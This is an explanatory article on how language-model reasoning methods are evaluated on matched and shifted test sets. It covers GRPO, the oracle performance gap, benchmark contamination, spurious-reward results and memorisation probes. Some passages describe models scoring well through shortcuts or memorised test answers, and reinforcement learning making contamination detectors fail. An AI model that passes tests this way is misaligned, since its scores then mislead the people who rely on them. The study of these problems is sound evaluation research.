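# In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests of language-model reasoning methods: what a gain on each shows

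## What do "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of text. This first round of learning is called pretraining. Much recent research tries to make these models better at reasoning, which means solving problems that take several steps, such as those in mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. A *method* is anything researchers apply to a given model for that purpose: a prompt, further training, or a way of using more computation on each answer.

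An in-distribution (ID) test uses new problems from the same source as the problems researchers used to develop the method. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses problems that differ from those in some chosen way. The results often disagree, partly because different papers use these labels for quite different tests.

### Distributions, splits and starting models

A distribution of problems is a rule for how likely each possible problem is to appear. For example, a publisher's school worksheets might contain almost entirely shopping problems with small whole numbers and two steps of arithmetic. Under that distribution, two-step shopping problems are common, problems about train timetables are rare, and problems in Finnish almost never occur. Nobody writes such a rule down, so researchers treat the problems they have from the source as a sample from the distribution.

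The traditional test randomly splits a collection of problems into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which researchers use to score it. Because the split is random, the two sets resemble each other in subject, difficulty and style. *When2Think* (2026) describes MATH-500, a test that recurs throughout this research, as 500 problems sampled uniformly from the test portion of MATH, a collection of competition problems, to keep the original mix of topics and difficulty. A *matched test set* holds problems from the same source as the training or development problems, but not among them. MATH-500 is a matched test set for a method trained on MATH. A *shifted test set* holds problems that differ from the training or development problems in a stated way. When the method is only a prompt, the development problems are the ones its designers tried while adjusting the wording.

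A score alone is weak evidence about a method, because the model could already solve some of the problems without it. Researchers therefore also score the *starting model*, which is the model before they apply the method, and call the difference the *gain*. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares models given extra training in reasoning with matched models that were not. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.8% without the reasoning training and 70.8% with it, a gain of 21 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 70.7% without the training and 76.4% with it, a gain of 5.7 points.

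### Chain of thought, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-3 4B, many times on GSM8K problems, changing only what it had to write. The model solved 14.9% of the matched test when trained to give only the answer, and 67.5% when trained to write out reasoning in the style of a larger Gemma model. Length alone does not explain the gain, because inserting eight unrelated steps from other problems into short chains made them about nine times longer but cut the score from 59.0% to 23.0%.

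That experiment used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given solutions by raising the probability of each piece of text in a solution, given the text before it. People may write the solutions, or a bigger model may generate them, in which case a filter removes those that end in a wrong answer. When the solutions come from a stronger reasoning model, researchers often call this distillation.

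In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model trains on solutions it writes itself. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. A widely used version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes a group of complete solutions, called *rollouts*, for each problem. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of each rollout as its reward (1 or 0) minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 3 rollouts out of 10 are correct, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each correct rollout gets a weight of roughly +1.5 and each wrong one roughly −0.65. If all ten are correct or all ten are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

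### Why anyone tests on shifted problems

The simplest reason to test a reasoning method out of distribution is that users bring problems from outside the test set, such as homework from another publisher or a spreadsheet with a mistake in it. They want to know whether the method will still improve the model's answers on those problems.

The other reason is that a model can score well in a way its developers didn't intend. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on how language systems handle new data and describes how quickly scores on random splits rose. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, scores went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. Some of that success came from shortcuts. One popular task gives a model two sentences and asks whether the second follows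 from the first or contradicts it. The crowd workers who wrote the examples tended to put a negation in the contradictory sentences, and models could often find the right label from the second sentence alone. A random split can't expose such a shortcut, because the test set has the same pattern as the training set.

### One problem, six shifts

Suppose a model trains on the shopping worksheets, where every quantity is below ten and every problem about change has the same form. Suppose it also learns a shortcut, which is to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the product from the third. On a matched test set, the shortcut gets every answer right.

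| Kind of shift | Problem | Right answer | Shortcut gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mia buys 3 notebooks at 4 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get? | 8 | 8 |
| New numbers | She buys 17 notebooks at 26 euros each and pays with 500 euros. | 58 | 58 |
| Greater length or difficulty | She buys 3 notebooks at 4 euros each, 2 pens at 1 euro each and a bag at 5 euros, and pays with 20 euros. | 1 | −10 |
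| Recombined skills | She buys 3 notebooks at 4 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note, after a 25% discount. (The worksheets have discount problems, but never together with change.) | 11 | 8 |
| Changed rules | The original problem, in a country that writes its numbers in base 8. | 4 | 8 |
| Changed wording or format | Mia, who is 9, buys 3 notebooks at 4 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. | 8 | −23 |
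| Another subject | Write a program that returns the change for any quantity, price and payment. | a working program | nothing usable |

The problem in the row with new numbers is shifted only if the worksheets did not already contain quantities like 17 and prices like 26; otherwise it is another matched problem. The shortcut still works with unfamiliar numbers, so a test that changes only the numbers can reveal weak arithmetic or memorised answers but miss a faulty procedure.

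The base-8 row differs from the others because it can change the right answer to the same input. Hupkes and colleagues write the distribution of inputs *x* and correct outputs *y* as *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*). In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same, as with extra pens and irrelevant ages. In a *label shift*, the same input acquires a different right answer. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. If the text of the problem mentions base 8, the shift is a covariate shift, and a model that takes this into account has a fair chance of answering correctly. If the text doesn't mention it, better reasoning would not help, and it is hard to say what a good answer would be.

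Ready-made tests exist for several of these rows. GSM-Symbolic rephrases GSM8K problems and varies their difficulty, GSM-IC adds irrelevant sentences, and GSM-Hard makes the arithmetic more complex. Many tests combine several kinds of change. *When2Think* includes one that combines paraphrases, new numbers, inserted distractors and altered reasoning structure, so a lower total score does not show which of these caused the drop.

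### One label, many tests

In *EchoRL* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement-learning method, the in-distribution tests are MATH-500, Minerva, and the 2024 and 2025 exams of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils. The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests are ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, three multiple-choice sets that lean towards science and general knowledge. Since the mathematics tests come from several different sources, "in-distribution" in *EchoRL* can only mean that the subject is the same. *LEEPS* (2026) divides its tests in much the same way.

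Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, instead count the same AIME problems as OOD. They train on s1K, a set of 1,000 hard questions, and use a separate 1,000 questions from the same sources as a matched test. Their OOD tests are five other mathematics sets, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH-500. This usage is defensible and stricter than the one in *EchoRL*, but the OOD tests differ only modestly from the training data, because s1K itself contains plenty of competition mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) uses the label more broadly, grouping AIME problems with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so OOD covers both another mathematics contest and general science.

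Elsewhere the label means only a change of subject. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports "out-of-domain" accuracy on science questions and programming tasks. On 5,489 such items, the starting model scored 53.5%, and the four trained versions averaged between 54.2% and 56.6%. Tan and colleagues avoid much of the confusion by using three tiers of tests after training on mathematics. The first tier is 500 held-out problems from the training source, the second is other mathematics sets, which they call in-domain, and the third is code, logic and science, which they call out-of-domain. The second tier includes AIME 2024 and MATH-500, two of the tests that Li and colleagues call OOD.

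Prasad and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in two senses in one paper. For models trained on GSM8K, it covers reworded, padded and harder variants of the problems. For Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators, they train on easy settings of tasks such as converting numbers between bases and rotating a matrix. The OOD test combines harder settings of the same tasks with task types absent from training, such as counting primes. The model that wrote chains of thought in the larger Gemma's style scored 57.7 on the in-distribution test and 11.7 on the OOD test. Both scores are averages over several tasks. Because the OOD average mixes harder puzzles with unfamiliar ones, a model that could only handle harder versions of familiar tasks might get the same score as one that could only handle new tasks.

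The OOD test used by Kini and colleagues differs even more from all of these. It consists of news questions from August to December 2025, later than the training data of every model in the study, and the preferred response is to decline to answer. Ordinary instruction-tuned models declined 24.5% of the time, and models with GRPO-style training declined 16.7% of the time. The lower rate counts as a loss of robustness, perhaps a worrying one, but it measures how often a model declines questions it can't answer, not whether a gain in mathematics would carry over to harder mathematics. A statement such as "the method gains two points out of distribution" therefore means little without knowing what the training problems were and how the test differs from them.

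### In-distribution relative to which data?

Most of these labels compare the test with the problems used in fine-tuning, but a language model has already learned from its pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues therefore treat pretraining, fine-tuning and test data as three separate distributions, with a possible shift between any two of them. For example, if a model is fine-tuned on shopping worksheets and tested on AIME 2024, the shift from the worksheets is large, but the shift from the pretraining data may be small because competition problems and their solutions are common on the web. The pretraining data may even contain the test problems themselves, which is known as contamination.

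Apparent robustness is hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or hidden assumptions change. Outsiders can seldom check for this resemblance, because developers rarely publish the data. Hupkes and colleagues use the term *assumed shift* for cases where a study assumes that test and training data differ without verifying it. MATH-500 offers only a limited guarantee of separation, since its problems were kept out of one particular training collection, PRM-800K, but a later model may still have seen them in pretraining.

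One way around this difficulty is to build a model whose whole training history is known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this on a very small scale, training a model from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. It then inserts typos, one per word, into a chosen percentage of the words. Any typo is new to this model, and the percentage sets the size of the shift. The drawback is that the model can do little except tell simple stories. For the large models that people use, "out-of-distribution" nearly always means only that the test differs from the fine-tuning or development problems.

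### A fall in score and a lost gain

Two different quantities go by phrases like "it doesn't generalise". One is the fall in score when a model moves from a matched to a shifted test. The other is the loss of the method's gain. An invented example with four scores keeps them apart:

| | Matched test | Shifted test | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| With the method | 70 | 50 | 20 |
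| Gain | 10 | 10 | |

The method's full 10-point gain remains on the shifted problems, even though the model with the method drops 20 points, because those problems are harder for both models. If the bottom right score were 40 instead of 50, the drop would be 30 points and the gain would be zero. In general, the lost gain equals the drop with the method minus the drop without it, so calculating it requires testing the starting model on both sets as well.

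Published measures do not always make this distinction. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists an "ID-OOD performance gap", defined as the difference between one model's scores on the two kinds of data. In the example, that gap is 20 both with and without the method. The gap is a reasonable measure of how far to trust a model on unfamiliar problems, but it does not show what the method contributed.

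In real experiments, the score can rise under distribution shift. Li and colleagues' method, ED-GRPO, adds a term to GRPO to push the model towards more varied solutions. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on s1K, so the gains below come from the reinforcement learning alone. Each score is based on one answer per problem.

| Test | Starting model (%) | With ED-GRPO (%) | Gain (points) |
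|---|---|---|---|
| s1K held-out questions (matched) | 34.6 | 38.6 | 4.0 |
| Olympiad Bench (shifted) | 40.4 | 43.9 | 3.5 |
| MATH-500 (shifted) | 74.6 | 77.6 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2024 (shifted) | 13.3 | 23.3 | 10.0 |

Accuracy on MATH-500 is about double that on the matched test because its problems are easier, but the gain is a little smaller, at 3.0 points rather than 4.0. As a share of the problems the starting model got wrong, however, the net improvement is larger on MATH-500 (12%) than on the matched test (6%), because the starting model made far fewer mistakes on MATH-500. The 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three more problems solved out of 30.

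## What does a gain on a matched test set show?

A gain on a matched test set estimates how much a method would help on other problems from the same source. For example, ED-GRPO's gain of 4.0 points on held-out s1K questions suggests an improvement of about that size on other questions collected in the same way. It isn't evidence of the method's effect on questions from other sources unless there is separate reason to think they are similar.

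### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a test has *n* problems, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the model solves problem *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The test score is the average

*Â* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

and it serves as an estimate of *A*, the probability that the model solves a problem drawn at random from the source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for this to work. The test problems must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one and the same distribution. And there must be enough of them for the average to settle near *A*.

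Independence and random drawing make the estimate unbiased, which means that the scores from many test sets of the same kind would average out to *A*. A larger test makes a single score more precise but doesn't remove bias. A gain is the difference between two such scores, so it is unbiased under the same conditions.

A test set can easily lose its independence even if no one trains on it. Researchers who save intermediate versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best test score will tend to choose one that scored well partly by chance. The same thing can happen across a whole field over several years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists as a standing criticism that researchers may gradually overfit to the benchmarks they share.

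The guarantee is enough for some users. If the publisher of the shopping worksheets wants a model to check the answers in next year's edition, and the same people will write it to the same template, the publisher should pick the model with the best matched score. Even the multiply-and-subtract shortcut would be good enough, though it would start to fail if one of the writers added a discount. Anyone who wants to conclude that the model is good at arithmetic, or at reasoning, needs what Freiesleben and Zezulka describe as additional assumptions, and evidence for them.

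### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, argue that for reinforcement learning even the held-out test has lost much of its value. They train two copies of a model by the same method, one on a benchmark's training split and the other on its test split, and score both on the test split. They call the copy that trained on the test split the oracle. If *P*(train) and *P*(test) are the two copies' scores, the Oracle Performance Gap is

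OPG = (*P*(test) − *P*(train)) / *P*(test)

so it is a share of the oracle's score and not a number of points. With reinforcement learning on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 74.04% after training on the training split and 74.00% after training on the test split. The gap is (74.00 − 74.04) / 74.00, or −0.05%. With supervised fine-tuning the scores were 42.00% and 64.20%, and the gap is (64.20 − 42.00) / 64.20, or 34.6%.

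The experiments use instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of two sizes and four benchmarks: MATH, GSM8K, HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams) and DeepScaler (an in-house collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems). Chen and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using five rollouts per problem for five epochs (passes through the data). They also repeated the training on random parts of the training split, because the test splits are much smaller. The table gives their scores in per cent and adds the gap for the runs on a tenth of the training data, calculated with the same formula.

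| Benchmark and model size | Starting model | RL on 10% of training split | RL on full training split | RL on test split | Gap, full split | Gap, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 63.88 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 82.95 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
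| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38 | 34.12 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.8% | 2.4% |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| HeadQA, 3B | 54.96 | 62.98 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 72.94 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps on the full split with another reinforcement-learning algorithm (DAPO), with Llama-3-8B, on three question-answering sets outside mathematics, and under various training and sampling settings. The oracle did better in all 24 of these additional comparisons, by at most 1.6%. Many of them probably share the same trained models, so they are not 24 independent results, but they suggest that seeing the test problems helps a little.

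### Two readings of a gap near zero

Chen and colleagues see the near-zero gap as a flaw in the benchmarks. They argue that if a model gains nothing from training on the test problems, the test split must be largely redundant with the training split. In their view, researchers can then no longer use the test split to distinguish real generalisation from pattern matching or to measure further progress.

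The same numbers support a much more favorable reading. A held-out test is meant to catch models that have learned little beyond their training problems. A model that had memorized answers would do far better on its training problems than on new ones, so a gap near zero means that reinforcement learning led the model to memorize very few answers. On this reading, the split works as intended, and the 5.2-point gain on MATH is a fair estimate of the gain on other MATH problems.

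The runs on a tenth of the data help to decide between the two, and the answer depends on the benchmark. On MATH, the 7B model got 4.84 of its 5.24 points of gain from a tenth of the training problems. The other nine-tenths added almost nothing, which fits the charge of redundancy. The charge fails on GSM8K, where the 3B model gained nothing on the held-out test from a tenth of the problems and 4 points from all of them. HeadQA lies in between. A tenth of the problems brought most of the gain at both sizes, but training on all of them added another 4.3 points for the 3B model and 2.3 for the 7B model. A gap of 5.7% on GSM8K is larger than the 4.7% that Chen and colleagues report there for supervised fine-tuning and treat as a sign of a working test, although they describe the gap as consistently low whatever the amount of data.

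The small runs are also good evidence that the MATH gain didn't come from memorisation, though they don't show what the model did learn. If a tenth of the problems is enough, the model probably learned something that applies to nearly all of them, such as setting out the work fully, finishing within the length limit or putting the answer where the answer extractor looks for it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that even training on a single problem raised scores on MATH-500, and that they kept rising after the model had mastered that problem. The training probably drew out abilities the model already had rather than teaching it much new mathematics.

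The formula compares a method with itself on two sets of training problems, so the stronger claim, that these benchmarks can't distinguish between methods, doesn't follow from the gap. Testing that claim requires comparing different methods, and on the same MATH test, reinforcement learning scored 32 points higher than supervised fine-tuning.

Training on the test problems can also raise the score above the oracle's 74.00%. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, ran reinforcement learning directly on the MATH-500 problems without using the correct answers, and rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. Qwen2.5-7B went from 60.5% to 80.5%. They began from the plain pretrained version and used 32 rollouts per problem where Chen and colleagues used five, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show that the 74% limit comes from one training recipe rather than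 from the test. In another run, with a related model trained on mathematics, supplying the true answers brought little improvement over the majority vote. This also suggests that models learn little from the answers themselves in reinforcement learning of this length.

With longer training, gains on the training problems can stop carrying over to a matched test set. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. For the first five, success on the training problems and on MATH-500 rose together. After that, training success rose by more than 8 points, from 68.69% to 77.06%, while the MATH-500 score stayed at about 72%. *RLoop* (2025) reports a similar split between training reward and validation performance. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026)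 reports that reinforcement learning also affects wording. A model's solutions to problems it has trained on become more and more alike, while its solutions to unseen problems stay varied.

The optimistic reading is mostly right for five epochs but would probably be wrong for twenty, because an oracle trained that long might well have pulled ahead. A held-out score would have shown the stall in either case, which is a good reason to keep using one.

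### The supervised models got worse

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning looks less dramatic when one includes the starting model, which Chen and colleagues list in a separate table. These are the scores of the 7B model, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT on training split | SFT on test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.7% |
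| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.0% |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.0% |

Every model fine-tuned on the training split scored lower after fine-tuning than before, and so did all four 3B models. On MATH, fine-tuning lowered the score by 26.8 points. Even the oracle, which was tested on the problems it had trained on, lost 4.6 points. The 34.6% gap is therefore between a large loss and a small one, whereas the gap under reinforcement learning is between two gains of about 5 points.

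This weakens the contrast considerably. Seeing the test solutions may have helped the supervised oracle, and some of that help may have been memorisation. But when a model drops from 68.80% to 42.00%, training has damaged an ability it already had, beyond any failure to generalise, so the gap mixes this damage with any effect of memorising. The oracle may also have been damaged less because it trained for fewer updates. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, so with batches of 512, five epochs come to roughly 70 updates on the training split and 13 on the test split. The difference in updates can't be the whole explanation, since GSM8K has the smallest gap of the four. In the HeadQA row, the oracle's score matches the starting model's to two decimal places, and the same is true of the 3B model (54.96%), which looks more like a copying error than a result.

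Fine-tuning an already tuned model on solutions from another source often makes it worse at first, but it can recover with further training. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, starting from models in the same Qwen2.5 family. The 1.5B and 3B models never got back to their starting averages over eight mathematics tests. The 7B model rose above its starting average from the fifth epoch, although its score on one of the eight tests, Minerva, fell from 37.1% to 28.3%. A fair comparison of memorisation under the two kinds of training would need a supervised model that had improved, as this 7B model did.

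The same paper also gives a reason for caution about the smaller gains from reinforcement learning. It reports that the untrained 3B model scores 86.9% on GSM8K and 65.2% on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues report 83.02% and 62.20% for the untrained model, and 87.04% and 64.62% after reinforcement learning. The two laboratories' scores for the untrained model differ by about as much as the reported gain from training. A gain is meaningful only when both scores come from the same evaluation set-up, and even then it may not carry over to another laboratory's prompt and sampling settings.

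### Five models, five levels of difficulty

Chen and colleagues suspect that averages hide the failures. Besides testing on semantically distant problems and counterfactual rules, they ran an experiment within MATH that varies only the difficulty. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to sort the problems into five levels, from direct application of a formula (level 1) to reasoning from first principles (level 5). They trained five copies of each Qwen model by reinforcement learning, each on a single level, and tested every copy on all five levels.

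The five 7B models averaged between 78.6% and 80.1%, compared with 77.6% for the starting model. Their scores on level 5 alone ranged more widely, from 52.0% to 64.0%, so someone who saw only the averages would have wrongly concluded that the five models were equivalent.

Much of that spread, however, arises because the test problems in this part of the experiment were the training problems. The model trained on level 5 had already practised the questions on which it scored 64.0%, while the other four models scored between 52.0% and 57.0%. On separate level-5 problems, the model trained on level 5 scored 52.5%, only 2.5 points above the starting model. This looks like memorisation, which the near-zero gap had seemed to rule out, although the 3B model shows no such pattern.

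A second version of the experiment used held-out problems, with equal numbers from each level. All its scores are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 problems per level, each worth 2.5 points. The table shows the scores, in per cent, of the copies trained on the easiest level and on the hardest level.

| Test problems | 3B, starting model | 3B, trained on level 1 | 3B, trained on level 5 | 7B, starting model | 7B, trained on level 1 | 7B, trained on level 5 |
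|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Level 2 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Level 3 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Level 4 | 65.0 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| Level 5 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Average | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |

A test of whether training carries over from one difficulty level to another should compare the trained model with the starting model on the same problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems carries over to easy ones much better than the reverse. One of their illustrations, from the first version of the experiment, is that the 7B model trained on level 5 scored 94.5% on level 1, while the one trained on level 1 scored only 52.0% on level 5. But the starting model had already scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level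 5, so neither kind of training improved the score on the other level.

The asymmetry is plausible for the 3B model but barely visible for the 7B model. Training the 3B model on level 5 instead of level 1 lowered its score on the easiest problems by 2.5 points, while training it on level 1 instead of level 5 lowered its score on the hardest by 15. For the 7B model, the corresponding drops were zero and 2.5 points, and 2.5 points is a single problem. Chen and colleagues kept whichever checkpoint did best on this test set, so all the trained models' scores are probably a little too high.

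The 3B results also show how much a matched score depends on the test's mix of problems. On the balanced test, the copy trained on level 5 leads by 6.5 points. A user's problems might instead be 80% level 1 and 5% each of the other four levels. The copy trained on level 1 would then score 0.80 × 97.5 + 0.05 × (82.5 + 75.0 + 72.5 + 32.5) = 91.1%, and the copy trained on level 5 would score 90.9%. The lead disappears, although neither model has changed and every problem still comes from MATH. Chen and colleagues are right to ask for scores for each level, which would let users calculate the average for their own mix.

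Other experiments disagree about whether training at one difficulty carries over to easier or harder problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had done on them, divided each benchmark into ten levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Scores improved on neighbouring levels, but the gains shrank for levels further away in either direction, and scores sometimes fell below the starting model's. The study used supervised fine-tuning, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small graph problems raised scores on larger ones for every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO did best.

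The length of training also matters. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on hard problems brings modest gains overall and, if it goes on for long, makes models forget easy ones. They saw this in a small image-recognition experiment, where the hard cases were digits that had been rare in the first round of training. Training on the rare digits at first raised the share of images that the model got right at least once in several attempts, but that share later fell as errors on the common digits increased.

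## What if the model had met the test problems before?

A held-out test guards against memorisation only if its problems are new to the model, but the pretraining data may already contain them. If the model has memorised some of the solutions, the test partly measures memory.

Subtracting the starting model's score doesn't always remove the effect of stored answers, even though the starting model has stored the same ones, because models don't always produce the answers they have stored. Suppose that, on a test of 100 problems, the starting model can work out 40 and has stored the answers to 30 others. With the usual prompt it produces only 10 of those 30, so it scores 50. A method that makes stored answers easier to retrieve might bring out 25 of the 30. The score would then rise to 65, a gain of 15 points, although the model would still solve only 40 in 100 new problems of the same kind.

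Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, produced this effect deliberately in four small models. They continued pretraining two copies of each model, each on 25 billion tokens (pieces of text). Only one copy's data included the test problems of GSM8K and of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, which appeared five times each near the start. That copy's advantage on the tests jumped at first but had almost vanished by the end of pretraining. Both copies then received the same training on clean problems, either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and the advantage returned, at more than 2 points in nearly every case and 4 points in the smallest model. Because the two copies were about level before this last stage, the returned advantage inflates the gain measured from it. The error bars leave out variation between training runs, so the individual figures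 are uncertain, but the pattern recurs across models and both kinds of training.

### Rewards that carry no information

The dispute over contamination in widely used models grew out of a strange result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and changed only the reward rule. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

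| A rollout earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts some answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which solutions are right, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Anyone who had run only the experiment in the first row would have attributed all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers. With the coin toss as a control, the gain attributable to correct answers is 7.7 points.

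Shao and colleagues suggested that the training brought out useful habits the model had learned in pretraining. Their main example is that the starting model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although nothing ran the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose as high as 95.6%. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised the score to 64.4% without any training, so changing the prompt was enough to get much of the gain.

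Two of their other results fit contamination better. First, random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and often hurt them. Second, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points (about three problems), compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. But on the 2025 exam, which is newer than every model in the study, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

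### Can the model finish a problem it has only half seen?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested directly for memorized problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave a model the first 60% of a problem's text and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. Then they counted how often it reproduced the rest of the problem word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. The table gives both percentages.

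| Test (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered | Llama3.1-8B, completed | Llama3.1-8B, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC (83) | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva (272) | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

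The Qwen model correctly answers 72.2% of MATH-500 problems when given the full text. Its score falls by less than 19 points when two fifths of each problem are missing, and reasoning can't supply a condition the model has never read. In one example, the related Qwen2.5-7B received only the opening words of a problem, which asked how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 meet some condition. It filled in the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. The later Qwen3 models show the same pattern, with Qwen3-14B-Base completing 43.6% of the problems in MATH-500 and none in LiveMathBench.

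This is strong evidence that the model had stored much of MATH-500. A low figure is weaker evidence of a clean test, because the check only detects wording, and a model may have learned a solution from a paraphrase. A few completions don't prove exposure either, because the last words of a problem are sometimes easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, though both models are older than the exam.

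Contamination checks should come before the method is applied. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a standard detector scored 91.5% on a deliberately contaminated model, where guessing would score 50%. After the model had 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector's score fell close to 50%, while the model's test scores rose.

### What the same rewards did on new arithmetic

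Even if a model has memorized the test problems, its gain may have another cause, so Wu and colleagues repeated the training on problems that no model could have memorized. Their generator, RandomCalculation, starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. It joins two expressions at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and repeats this to build calculations of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 5-step problems and 700 10-step problems, and held back 300 of each for validation.

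The answers are often long decimals, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The correct reward is therefore graded. For a model's answer *a* and the true answer *b*, it is

*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + *ε*), 1)

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,586.5, the reward is about 0.75. If it gives 8,600, the reward is about 0.5.

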